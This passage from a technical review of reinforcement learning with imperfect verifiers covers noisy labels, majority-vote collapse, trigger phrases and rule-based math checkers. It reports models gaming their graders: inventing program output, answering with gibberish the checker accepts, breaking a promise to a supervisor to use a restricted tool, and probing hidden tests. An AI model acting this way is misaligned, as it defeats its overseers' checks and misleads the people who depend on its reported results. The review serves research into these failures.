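Active labels were worse at every error rate, and with 90% of the labels wrong they left the model below its starting point. Between 30% and 70%, the two kinds differed by less than two points on mathematics but by more on general science and knowledge tests. With half of the labels wrong, the model averaged 57.2 on those tests after training with inactive labels and 49.1 with active ones. The active labels were a harsh test because the researchers chose them to match what the policy was currently producing. A mistake in a real answer key stays the same throughout training, and the policy may rarely make it.

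Inactive labels lower a model's score more than the loss of data would suggest. In a larger experiment, a model trained on 4,000 problems, half of them with inactive labels, scored 40.5 even though it had 2,000 correct labels to learn from. The model trained on 800 problems, 10% of them with inactive labels, had 720 correct labels and scored 44.5. Differences between runs may account for some of this gap.

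A label that the policy produces only by accident can be even worse. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as labels, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. An answer will seldom match a random number, but if only one answer in a group of 16 does, it receives an advantage of +3.87. If most groups give no signal, these accidental matches may make up much of what the model learns from.

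In the early part of training, correct labels partly make up for wrong ones. Yang and colleagues observed that, with half of the labels wrong, the model's most common answer became more accurate at about the same rate on correctly and wrongly labelled problems. Only later did the wrongly labelled ones fall behind. They explain this by shared parameters, since what the model learns from one problem also helps it with others. In their theory, correct answers keep gaining on the mislabelled problems as long as the share of wrong labels is below

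ρ = γC / (γC + W)

where C and W are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled problems, and γ measures how much an update on one problem helps with another. If C and W are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third.

During this early period, the model's own answers can be used to correct the labels. Yang and colleagues replaced a label with the model's most common answer if that answer had been stable over time and its share of the model's answers was growing. With 50% active labels, the average score rose from 35.5 to 41.9, and with 50% inactive labels, it rose from 36.1 to 44.9. More than 90% of the answers that met both conditions were correct. At 90% active labels, the method reached only 25.1, since the model had few correct labels to learn from before the replacements began.

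### Answer keys written by the policy

Majority voting doesn't use the original answer key. The policy answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every response that matches it gets a reward of 1. Zuo and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 as test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). According to Gupta and Joshi, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 12.9 to 40.2. At the start of training, 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were.

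Labels can be right on only 37% of questions while 92% of rewards are right, because a wrong label can still give most answers the reward they deserve. When the label is right, all the rewards are right. On the 63% of questions with wrong labels, about 87% of the rewards must have been right for the overall figure to reach 92%. Suppose that three of 32 answers to a hard question share a wrong value, one answer is right, and the other 28 are wrong in different ways. The shared value wins the vote, so the three answers are wrongly rewarded and the right one is wrongly rejected. The other 28 are correctly rejected, so 87.5% of the rewards are right.

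This accuracy is misleading for the same reason as that of a verifier that rejects everything. GRPO gives each of the three rewarded answers an advantage of +3.11 and each of the others −0.32, so the few mistakes influence the update most. The correct rejections help somewhat, but they also make the right answer less likely.

As the policy becomes more confident, its wrong majorities grow larger. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 18 of 32 answers to a question share a wrong value, 10 are right and 4 are wrong in other ways. Majority voting rewards the 18, so only the 4 other wrong answers get the correct reward. Each of the 18 has an advantage of +0.88, while each of the 10 right answers has −1.13. The vote accepts 82% of the wrong answers and none of the right ones, which gives a J of −0.82. The wrong majority grows as the question is repeated in training.

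How much this matters depends on how often the majority is wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, it was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of problems from the 2024 AIME. Shen and colleagues compared training on majority answers with training on the true answers to the same questions. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, 95.5% of the majority rewards were right, and the model scored 69.6%, 1.3 points below the one trained on true answers. For Qwen3-1.7B on a set of AMC problems, 74.8% of the rewards were right and the gap was about 8.5 points. To reduce the gap, they added a second model, trained on other questions with known answers, that can reject the majority answer and evaluate the runner-up. This closed 38.5% of the gap on the AMC problems.

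### Why majority voting eventually collapses

With majority voting, the reward can keep rising without the answers getting any better. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed this for training with a KL penalty of strength β. If a share p of the policy's answers agrees with the majority, the ideal policy for the next round raises that share to

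p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1 and the example above, where 18 of 32 answers agree, three ideal rounds would raise the majority's share from 56% to 78%, 90% and then 96%, though an actual update moves only part of the way. The formula doesn't depend on whether the majority answer is right. He et al. prove that if the majority answer stays the same and its share keeps growing, the policy ends up giving that answer every time.

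The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority-vote answers matched or beat training on the true answers. Later, the majority reward kept rising while test accuracy fell. The researchers varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers, but performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. Even when they combined the most stable settings, training collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

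In another experiment, they trained the same model on 25 problems one at a time, with a reward based on confidence instead of a majority vote. The model's preferred answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became surer of the answer it already preferred. Yet when they trained on six problems where the most highly rewarded answer was usually wrong, two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. Becoming more confident can therefore help on problems where the model already leans towards the right answer, which may explain the early gains.

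This analysis treats each problem separately and does not explain why dataset size matters. He et al. found that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but runs with 512 or more consistently ended in reward hacking. Ding (2026) suggests in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that size matters because an error spreads from the answers to one question to the answers to all of them. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every problem.

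Ding's model has N questions with two possible answers each. The logit for a question is

z = u + λv

where u belongs to that question alone, v is a parameter that all the questions share, and λ is the strength of its influence. The shared parameter could be a preference for a certain number or format. Each question supplies only 1/N of the training signal, so with more questions, each one takes longer to settle on its majority answer. But v collects the signal from all of them, and a bias in v grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. A larger dataset therefore gives the shared bias more time to grow while the individual questions are still undecided. With three answers per question, a question counts as undecided until its preferred answer reaches a probability of 79%.

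Collapse becomes likely once the number of questions exceeds about

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the size of the initial bias, which comes from sampling noise, and G is larger when the model starts out less confident. If the preferred answer begins with a probability of 62%, G is 0.51. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the limit is about 900 questions, and doubling λ lowers it to about 220. These inputs are only illustrative.

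Ding tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory ranked individual runs by risk but underestimated how often they would collapse, partly because the connections between questions changed during training.

Checking some of the labels against an outside source can interrupt the process. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, provided the researchers chose those problems deliberately rather than at random. In another study, one model averaged 35.40 on nine tests when trained with a formal proof check on the majority answer, and 35.56 when trained on the true answers.

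## Errors the model can learn to trigger

An exploitable error can start out rare and still ruin training, because the policy learns to trigger it more often.

### How a rare flaw takes over

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Each kind of answer grows in proportion to its average reward minus the average reward of all answers. This rule is the replicator equation, which biologists use to model natural selection and to which Rad and colleagues compare GRPO. The policy gives three kinds of answer:

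- Right answers start at 20%, and the verifier accepts 80% of them.
- Wrong answers with a trigger start at 1%, and the verifier accepts all of them.
- Other wrong answers start at 79%, and the verifier accepts none of them.

At the start of training, the verifier accepts one wrong answer in 80, so its FPR is 1.25% and its J is 0.79. The table shows how the policy changes from there, with training time t in arbitrary units.

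| t | Right | Wrong with trigger | Other wrong | Accepted | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 79% | 17% | 1% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 53% | 4% | 43% | 47% | 9% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 79% | 9% | 13% | 72% | 41% | 0.39 |
| 5.8 | 83% | 13% | 3% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 10 | 73% | 27% | 0.1% | 85% | 99.6% | −0.20 |
| 20 | 27% | 73% | 0% | 95% | 100% | −0.20 |
| 30 | 5% | 95% | 0% | 99% | 100% | −0.20 |

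Early training looks excellent. Right answers and triggered answers both replace the ordinary wrong ones, and correctness quadruples. But as the ordinary wrong answers disappear, most of the wrong answers that remain contain the trigger, so the FPR climbs. Correctness peaks at the moment J reaches 0. Under this growth rule, the share of right answers c changes at the rate

dc/dt = J c(1 − c)

where J is the current value. The sign of J therefore gives the direction of learning throughout, as Rad and colleagues predict, yet the starting J of 0.79 gives no hint of the result at t = 30. The training reward gives no warning either, because the share of accepted answers never stops rising.

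If the verifier instead accepted a random 1.25% of wrong answers, J would also start at 0.79 but stay there, and correctness would pass 99% before t = 8.

### A stricter condition than J > 0

Triggered answers take over in the example because the verifier accepts 100% of them but only 80% of correct answers. If it accepted 70% of triggered answers, they would become more common at first and then die out, and the share of correct answers would approach 100%. That change would raise the starting J by less than 0.004.

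The example therefore calls for a stricter condition: of all the kinds of wrong answer the policy can reach, the verifier must accept none more often than it accepts right answers. J can't show whether a verifier meets this condition, because it weights each kind of wrong answer by how common it is now. If the verifier accepts some kinds of right answer more often than others, wrong answers should be compared with the kind it accepts most often, since that kind displaces the rest.

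The condition also shows how false negatives can make an exploitable error worse. If the verifier in the example accepted every right answer, right and triggered answers would grow at the same rate and keep their starting ratio of 20 to 1, so correctness would settle at 95%. Because it rejects a fifth of the right answers, they grow more slowly than the triggered ones, and correctness collapses.

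Whether the policy learns to use a trigger depends partly on how long training lasts. If the trigger started at 0.01% instead of 1%, correctness would peak at 99.5%, and triggered answers would overtake right ones at t = 38 instead of t = 15. A run that stopped at t = 20 would end with 97% right answers instead of 27%. A real policy also samples a limited number of answers, so a very rare trigger may never appear.

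The growth rule in the example probably exaggerates how fast rare triggers spread. The GRPO equation of Rad and colleagues also multiplies the push on each kind of answer by that kind's current probability, which slows the growth of rare kinds. The trigger would still take over eventually, but much later.

### Adding known flaws to an exact verifier

Egashira and colleagues tested such errors on sums of three to six decimal numbers, like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums exactly, so the researchers could add one flaw at a time and track the true reward and the error rates throughout training. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, and set the difficulty so that both answered about 20% of questions correctly at the start and about 90% after training without an added flaw. Each run lasted 500 steps, and at each step the model answered 64 new questions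 four times each.

The main experiments used four types of error:

- **Random errors.** The verifier accepted 20% or 50% of wrong answers, or rejected 20% or 50% of right ones.
- **Format errors.** It rejected right answers that contained the typesetting code for opening a displayed formula, or right answers that lacked it.
- **Tolerance errors.** It accepted wrong answers if they differed from the true value by less than 10%, or by less than 100%.
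- **Keyword errors.** It accepted any answer that contained a certain word, either "Certainly" or "python".

The table gives each trained model's pass@1, its average success rate on a single attempt, for 500 new questions. The last column gives the researchers' description of the training curve.

| Verifier | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% | – |
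| Error-free | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% | Delay |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% | Delay |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers with the code | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers without the code | 85.1% | 84.6% | Delay |
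| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts answers within 100% | 66.9% | 50.8% | Plateau |
| Accepts "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

For Qwen, accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered the score by 3.4 points, while accepting answers with one particular word lowered it by 21 points or wiped out nearly all of it. Two of the OLMo runs ended 9 and 13.5 points below clean training, which is a large gap to call a "delay". They might have caught up with more steps, but the experiment can't show whether they would have. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which normally shrinks it towards zero by the end of a run, so scores would have levelled off even if the model still had more to learn.

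The models in the plateau runs may also have learned less than the table suggests. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6, which makes outputs less random, raised the untrained Qwen model's score from 20.6% to 53.3%. The model trained with "Certainly" as the trigger scored only 11 points higher than that.

The plateaus arose because the verifier came to accept almost every answer, which left GRPO with almost no differences in reward to learn from. With the tolerance errors, the FPR rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. The models kept the arithmetic they had learned, because a nearly right answer still takes calculation. With the "Certainly" error, the models put the word at the start of otherwise ordinary solutions. Given 16 attempts, the Qwen model still solved 90.0% of the questions at least once, compared with 91.0% after clean training.

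With "python", the models learned to write something that looked like a program, invent its output, and give the invented number as the answer. Even with 16 attempts, Qwen solved only 4.0% of the questions. Using the error-free verifier on every second step prevented this collapse.

The models in the "python" runs collapsed even though J was never negative. The verifier accepted every right answer, so J was 1 − FPR, which can't fall below 0. The three-answer example is too optimistic on this point, because in it a trigger that the verifier accepts exactly as often as right answers only causes a plateau.

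A likely reason is that a language model can't produce right answers at will. Careful arithmetic initially earned a reward about a fifth of the time, while writing "python" earned one every time. To be safe, a verifier should therefore accept right answers strictly more often than any kind of wrong answer the model can learn to produce.

In a follow-up experiment that supports this, Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept the "python" answers only some of the time. When it accepted them 80% of the time, training was much slower than clean training but no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen model's true reward fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the trigger, and the training curve was close to that of clean training.

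The main pattern held in repeated runs with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter set of runs with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Which triggers spread

Egashira and colleagues propose that two measurements of the untrained model largely determine what a trigger will do. One is how often the trigger appears. The other, which they call conditional advantage, is how good the answers containing it tend to be:

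C = average of A* over the answers that contain the trigger

A* is the advantage an answer would have under a perfect verifier. In a group of eight answers with two right, a phrase in one right answer (A* = +1.73) and one wrong answer (A* = −0.58) has a C of +0.58. A phrase found only in wrong answers has a C of −0.58.

To test the idea, they collected 9,216 answers from the untrained OLMo model and looked for three-word phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained a separate model for each of 51 phrases, using a verifier that accepted any answer containing that phrase. The table shows one example of each combination.

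| Phrase | Initial frequency | C | Final true reward | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Used the phrase at each addition |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Used the phrase in correct solutions |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeated its instructions and gave no answer |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Solved the problem without the phrase |

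Phrases that tended to accompany right answers spread whether or not they were common, and training plateaued. Phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers caused a collapse if they were common, but died out and did almost no harm if they were rarer.

The harmless case is surprising because the verifier accepted every answer with "let me verify", and in the three-answer example a trigger that is always accepted never dies out. The researchers say the phrase didn't spread because it belonged to a less successful way of answering. Correct solutions also earned rewards, and learning to produce them moved the model away from the phrase.

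The two measurements are useful, but the test covered a narrow range. A "rare" phrase appeared in about 13 of the 256 answers in each step, so the results are weak evidence about a trigger that appears once in 10,000 answers. Each phrase also had only one run, and 18 of the 51 runs hit a time limit before reaching the planned 300 steps.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a related rule from evolutionary biology. If a trait depends only on the text of an answer, each update changes the trait's average level by

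change = Cov(w, s)

where s measures how much of the trait an answer has and w is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The trait spreads if the answers that have it tend to gain probability, whatever the reason. A perfect verifier would therefore also make a phrase such as "add the first" more common, just because it accompanies right answers. A verifier that accepts the phrase for its own sake adds to this push.

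The equation is exact, but applying it to a language model requires estimating the covariance from samples. Soubki and colleagues did this for a small Qwen model trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's choice was right. Their estimates closely matched the measured changes in how often the model followed wrong suggestions. In a simpler simulation, a trait that correlated with reward became more common, but a trait that no answer had at the start could not do so.

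The same limit applies to behaviours that designers want to encourage. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model to decline questions that it would otherwise get wrong. The starting model declined too rarely for reinforcement learning to strengthen the behaviour, so the developers first fine-tuned it on examples in which two thirds of the answers were refusals to guess.

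How much a flaw harms training therefore depends on the model. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the keyword test with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw had no effect. The tolerance errors, which caused only plateaus in the two main models, made this model collapse at every threshold except the smallest, 0.01%. The researchers suggest that this model could already produce nearly right answers, so rewarding them created little pressure to improve.

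Some triggers are hard to produce even when they are simple to describe. In another test, the verifier accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range. The FPR mostly stayed below 30%, and training was only delayed. Wider ranges were easier to hit, and some pushed the FPR to about 50% and caused a plateau. Ranges near 300 tokens harmed training the most, probably because answers settle at about that length in clean training.

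### Fewer errors and a worse result

Egashira and colleagues also cut the accepted range in half, so that the verifier accepted wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This verifier made strictly fewer errors than the one with the full range, and its FPR started lower. But the FPR still rose to nearly 100%, and the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo.

Suppose the true answer is 100. A verifier with a 10% tolerance on both sides accepts anything between 90 and 110. If the model's answers center on 100, small misses in either direction are still rewarded, so training doesn't push the answers away from 100. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, half of those small misses fall below the range and get no reward. Answers centered on 105 are more likely to be accepted, so training rewards a consistent overestimate.

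Halving the range improved the verifier's FPR, accuracy, precision and J on the untrained model's answers but made it worse for training. Any measure that only counts errors can therefore be misleading about how useful a verifier is for training.

### False negatives that the model avoids

Systematic false negatives did much less damage, because a model can often find another way to write a correct answer. The models that learned to leave out the typesetting code finished within half a point of the models from clean training.

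The researchers then tried an extreme version, in which the verifier rejected every answer in English. The false negative rate started close to 100%, so the models received almost no reward at first. But the verifier accepted a few correct answers, and both models eventually improved. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words, which exploited a flaw in the software that identified the language.

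This fits the condition above, which compares wrong answers with the right answers that the verifier accepts most often. A policy can still learn the task from a verifier that rejects 99% of right answers if it can find the 1% that the verifier accepts. But if the verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the policy learns nothing about that subject.

Accuracy also doesn't measure everything a designer wants. A model that has switched to Chinese still scores well on sums, but a designer who wanted English answers would call the training a failure.

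Avoiding one error can change whether a model exploits another. Egashira and colleagues combined the ban on English with the "Certainly" trigger and gave the ban priority when both applied. Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from writing "Certainly", so its training was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely under the same verifier.

### When accepted errors outgrow right answers

The "python" runs collapsed although the verifier accepted every right answer. Moya and colleagues analyse this situation, using "hack" to mean a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Because right answers and hacks both earn a reward of 1, the outcome depends on how an update to one kind of answer affects the other kinds.

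Let a be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, q the share of hacks among those, and z the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to right answers. For each group of answers, there is a direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the logarithm of that group's probability fastest. Let g be this direction for right answers, h for hacks and n for rejected answers, each with a length equal to the rate of increase. Then

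dz/dt = a(1 − a) [(h − g)·(g − n) + q|h − g|²]

Hacks gain on right answers whenever the sum in square brackets is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if changing the model to favour right answers over rejected ones also makes it favour hacks over right answers. For example, a model may learn to present its solutions confidently because right answers tend to be confident. If the verifier accepts any confident answer, this may increase the probability of hacks even more than that of right answers. The term is negative if learning to favour right answers over rejected ones makes hacks less likely relative to right answers.

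The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It grows with the share of hacks because every accepted hack contributes to the update, so an increase in hacks makes further increases easier.

Suppose the model has one right answer, one hack and one rejected answer, each with its own parameter. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so hacks gain only if q is above one half. With the starting shares of the three-answer example, 20% right and 1% triggered, q is about 5% and hacks would lose ground. In a real network, answers share parameters, which changes the threshold. If the leakage were −0.2 and the bias still 2q, hacks would gain once they made up more than a tenth of accepted answers. If the leakage were positive, they would gain from any starting share.

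This is one reason both measurements used by Egashira and colleagues matter. Initial frequency affects q, and conditional advantage roughly indicates whether learning to be right will also help the trigger. The correspondence is loose, and neither group tested it.

Whether correctness falls also depends on how common hacks are at the start. In a small simulation, Moya and colleagues started with hacks making up 10%, 30% or 50% of accepted answers. At 10%, correctness rose throughout the period they recorded. At 30%, it rose and then fell, as in the three-answer example. At 50%, it fell from the start.

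The analysis's two main assumptions are that the verifier has no false negatives and that training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate in continuous time, which leaves out sampling noise, finite steps, clipping, KL penalties and optimisers such as Adam. The researchers note that the condition for hacks to gain on accepted right answers still applies if the verifier rejects some right answers, but total correctness then also depends on what happens to those rejected answers. The condition describes only the current point in training, because the directions g, h and n change as the model learns, so hacks that are gaining now may stop gaining later.

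Moya and colleagues tested whether the effect appears in ordinary GRPO with a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The task was to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones were wrong, so copying the hint always earned a reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were right.

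Those figures imply a final J of about 0.006. Correctness can therefore fail to rise even while J is positive, if the verifier accepts some kinds of wrong answer and rejects others. The experiment made hacking easy, though, because the prompt supplied the hack and the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of answers that contained as many hacks as right answers.

### Models that reason about their grader

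In most of these experiments, a policy had to write a trigger by chance before training could reinforce it. A model that reasons about what its verifier checks might find a rare trigger much sooner.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a related tendency called reward-seeking, in which a model represents the grader (their word for whatever scores its answers) and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. To measure this, they fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. If each copy then behaved the way the grader in its own documents preferred, the model was following the grader.

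The researchers applied the method to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that a late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Sensitivity to the grader also trended upwards over the run in tests of coding style, while sensitivity to other authorities changed little.

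Such models would probably find rare triggers more easily, because they could write something they would almost never produce by chance if their reasoning suggested that the grader would reward it. The study didn't test this. In the three-answer example, a trigger that starts out more common takes over much sooner. If reinforcement learning makes models more reward-seeking, they could find triggers later in training that they couldn't find earlier.

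Some observations support the inference. Højmark and colleagues report that o3 checkpoints searched for or read the grader in up to a third of samples in some tests. They also cite an evaluation by METR, an independent testing organisation, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. Both are attempts to find out what a verifier checks instead of relying on an answer that passes by luck. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models trained in four environments with loopholes often learned to exploit them without instructions to do so. However, learning to exploit a loophole does not require reasoning about the grader.

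More varied training may strengthen the model's tendency to guess what the grader wants, because this is useful in many environments, while any one way of triggering an error works in only a few. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning could dominate even from a lower starting probability if the training was diverse enough.

However, the invented documents told the models what the grader rewarded, whereas a model in training would have to discover a flaw that its designers had missed, and it might guess wrong. OpenAI describes how a model can recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to reduce such mistakes.

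A model also doesn't need to understand its grader to exploit it. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that habitually adds a line of code to skip difficult tests, without reasoning about rewards. Researchers could test the inference directly by training an early and a late checkpoint against the same verifier, with the same rare trigger, and counting how many answers each writes before it first uses the trigger.

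## What happens with real answer checkers and unit tests

In most of the experiments so far, researchers added the errors themselves. Checkers in everyday use already make errors. Mathematics checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers, while unit tests err mostly by accepting wrong programs.

### Why mathematics checkers reject right answers

A wrong answer rarely matches the reference answer by accident, but a rule-based checker rejects any right answer written in a form its rules don't cover. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using GPT-4o to judge which answers were right. On four sets of mathematics problems, at least 98% of the accepted answers were right, but the checkers rejected between 5% and 22% of the right ones. One rejected answer was 45°, where the reference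 answer was π/4. On a dataset that also covers physics and finance, the checkers rejected between 42% and 65% of right answers.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided the need for a judge by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a final full stop. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is therefore a mistake. The table shows how many rewritten answers four checkers accepted. The last column leaves out 2,000 reference answers that Xin had made up to cover rare forms.

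| Checker | Accepted, all answers | Accepted, answers from real datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| Three-stage comparison of text, numbers and algebra | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, default setting for typeset formulas | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, setting for plain expressions | 53.8% | 57.5% |

The last two rows are two settings of the same software library, yet they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten answers. The 41-point spread in the first column slightly overstates the differences, because Xin scored each checker only on the forms it is meant to handle, so the four were not tested on exactly the same set.

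With Math-Verify's default setting, 93.0% of the mistakes involved whitespace or punctuation, and Xin concludes that most of the problem is simple formatting rather than difficult mathematics. But that share depends on the mix of answers in the test, where about half of the rewritten answers differed from the original only in whitespace or punctuation. The checker rejected 37.2% of these and 37.5% of rewritten sets, so whitespace caused more mistakes mainly because the test contained more of it. Models write answers in a different mix. On the real answers that Huang and colleagues collected, Math-Verify accepted between 88% and 95% of the right ones. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a reasoning model, notes that Math-Verify can still misjudge unusual formatting and problems with several answers.

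The three-stage checker never rejected a right answer, but it gave no verdict on 12.7% of them because it could not parse them. If the training software treats a missing verdict as a rejection, the effect on the policy is the same as that of a wrong rejection, but the problem needs a different fix.

The same checker also produced false positives because it accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference, such as 10,001 for 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was above 10,000 and none when it was below. Xin ran no training, but a policy would have to come very close to the right number to exploit this flaw, and a tolerance this narrow caused no collapse in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues.

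### What repairing the rejections gains

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often a rule checker's rejections are mistakes. They had a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer more than 250,000 problems four times each and collected 226,000 answers that the checker had rejected. Two language models then re-examined these, and an answer counted as right only if both models judged it right. By this standard, 87,000 (38.5%) were right. The researchers read 200 of these themselves and found one that was wrong. The most common cause of the mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

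The 38.5% is a share of rejections, whereas a false negative rate is a share of correct answers. The model gave about a million answers. If the checker accepted most of the others, 87,000 wrongful rejections imply a false negative rate of a little over 10%, close to the 10.4% that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500.

These errors hurt training more on hard questions, where few answers in a group are right. Xu, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 hard problems with eight answers per group. Early in training, the checker marked every answer wrong in 50% of groups, while the language models did so in only 35%. The 15-point difference comes from groups with right answers that GRPO could have learned from if the checker had not rejected them all.

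To recover these answers, the researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they called TinyV, to recheck whatever the rule checker rejected. This added 6% overhead to training. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64 | 68.68 | 62.65 | 69.08 |
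| MATH-500 | 72.40 | 73.40 | 79.80 | 80.80 |
| AMC | 44.58 | 43.37 | 48.19 | 53.01 |
| OlympiadBench | 31.65 | 32.40 | 38.04 | 37.00 |
| Average | 51.82 | 54.46 | 57.17 | 59.97 |

Much of the average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that the researchers picked because their answers are hard to check. On the other three tests, TinyV raised the first model's average score by 0.2 points and the second's by 1.6. The researchers also trained the models on problems where the checker was known to fail, so the gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary dataset.

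However, the scoring may understate the benefit. Xu, Li and colleagues used language models to score HardVerify-Math, but they scored the other three tests with the same rule checker that provided the training reward. A model trained only with that checker may be more likely to write answers in the form it accepts.

Huang and colleagues found a gain of similar size without selecting problems in this way. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, a mathematics dataset, and reported the best checkpoint of each run. Training with Math-Verify alone raised the average score on six tests from 41.0 to 55.0. When an untuned DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters rechecked the answers Math-Verify rejected, the score reached 57.3, but training took 25.7% longer.

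On the dataset that includes physics and finance, Math-Verify rejected 53% of correct answers, but training with it raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, from 36.4% to 41.4%. Adding a model that other researchers had built to check answers raised accuracy to 45.0%, which is only seven more correct answers on the 198-question test. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also reports that a strong model verifier matters more when the training answers are harder to check.

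### A more accurate checker that the policy exploited

Huang and colleagues then tried to improve their DeepSeek model by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 examples of correct verdicts. The tuned model recognised 62% of the right answers that Math-Verify had rejected, up from 49%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. But the policy trained with it reached a best score of 55.6, compared with 57.3 with the untuned model and 55.0 with rules alone.

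After about 450 steps, the training reward jumped while the true reward, as judged by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish, and the tuned verifier accepted both. The same thing happened on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1's mathematics problems, the policy scored 55.5, compared with 58.7 for rules alone. On the science questions, it scored 35.9%, one fewer correct answer than before training.

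The accuracy test could not have revealed this problem, because it used a model's real attempts at the questions. On DeepScaleR answers, the full system had a precision of 98.3% and accepted 97.3% of correct answers with the tuned model, compared with 98.6% and 96.8% with the untuned model.

The researchers therefore built a test of 471 problems with deliberately meaningless or manipulative answers. The tuned model accepted 29.5% of answers that consisted of empty symbols and 35.0% of those that opened with a phrase meant to sway it. The untuned model accepted fewer of these, 23.6% and 21.7%, but it accepted gibberish twice as often as the tuned model did.

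Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were not strong enough to exploit the untuned model, but writing a brace probably takes little skill. A trick that works a quarter of the time earns less reward than honest answers on any question the policy usually solves, so the policy needs a particular string that works far more often than the average. The tuned model may have had one that was easier to find, or the policy may have found one by chance in those runs.

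A third model, the three-billion-parameter xVerify, was much harder to fool. It gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning first. It accepted at most 1.1% of the answers in each of six representative attacks. During training, the reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the policy kept improving.

### Why unit tests accept wrong programs

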